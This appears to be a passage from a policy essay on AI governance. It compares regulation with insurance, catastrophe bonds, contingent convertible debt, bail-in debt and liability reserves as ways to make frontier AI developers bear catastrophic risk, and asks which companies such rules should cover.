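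Rules also have weaknesses. Most of the relevant experts work for the developers, and a regulator that required the wrong safeguard would make every company spend $1 billion on it. A charge based on risk would let each developer look for a cheaper way to achieve the same safety, but only if inspectors could measure how safe the result was. Trout acknowledges that insurers and regulators face much the same shortage of knowledge.

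Deciding which companies to cover is a problem for both approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules should apply to large developers instead of individual models. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, the month of the veto, almost certainly fell below that threshold yet outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing coverage on a company's total spending on AI research or computing instead. An insurance mandate could use the same test, which would also bring in models that a developer never sells.

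Most of the instruments need some help from the law. Some of that help concerns money, and some concerns safety directly.

| Instrument | Financial law it needs | Safety rules it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bond | A duty to buy cover | Access for inspectors, if the coupon is to follow safety |
| CoCo with a warning trigger | A duty to issue it | Independent tests and incident reports |
| Bail-in debt | Priority for victims and an authority to take over a failed developer | None |
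| Liability reserve | A minimum amount in a protected account | A standard safety assessment, if safer developers are to hold less |
| Insurance or a mutual | Clear liability and a duty to insure | Incident reports and access for inspectors |

Bail-in debt can work without safety rules because it mainly determines who gets paid after a failure. The CoCo depends on safety rules most, because without independent tests its trigger would rely on what the developer chose to look for and report. An insurer could write many of its own standards, but it would struggle to enforce them if developers could switch to a more lenient insurer.

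Trout also considers the danger that private inspectors would weaken public oversight, because a government that relied on insurers might never hire its own experts. Insurers have sometimes strengthened public oversight instead, as when American car insurers lobbied the government to require airbags. In nuclear power, the federal regulator can still revoke a plant's license, and Trout considers that threat an important backup when pressure from the industry's own inspectors fails. An AI mutual would probably need a regulator with similar powers, especially if one of its largest members refused to follow its standards.
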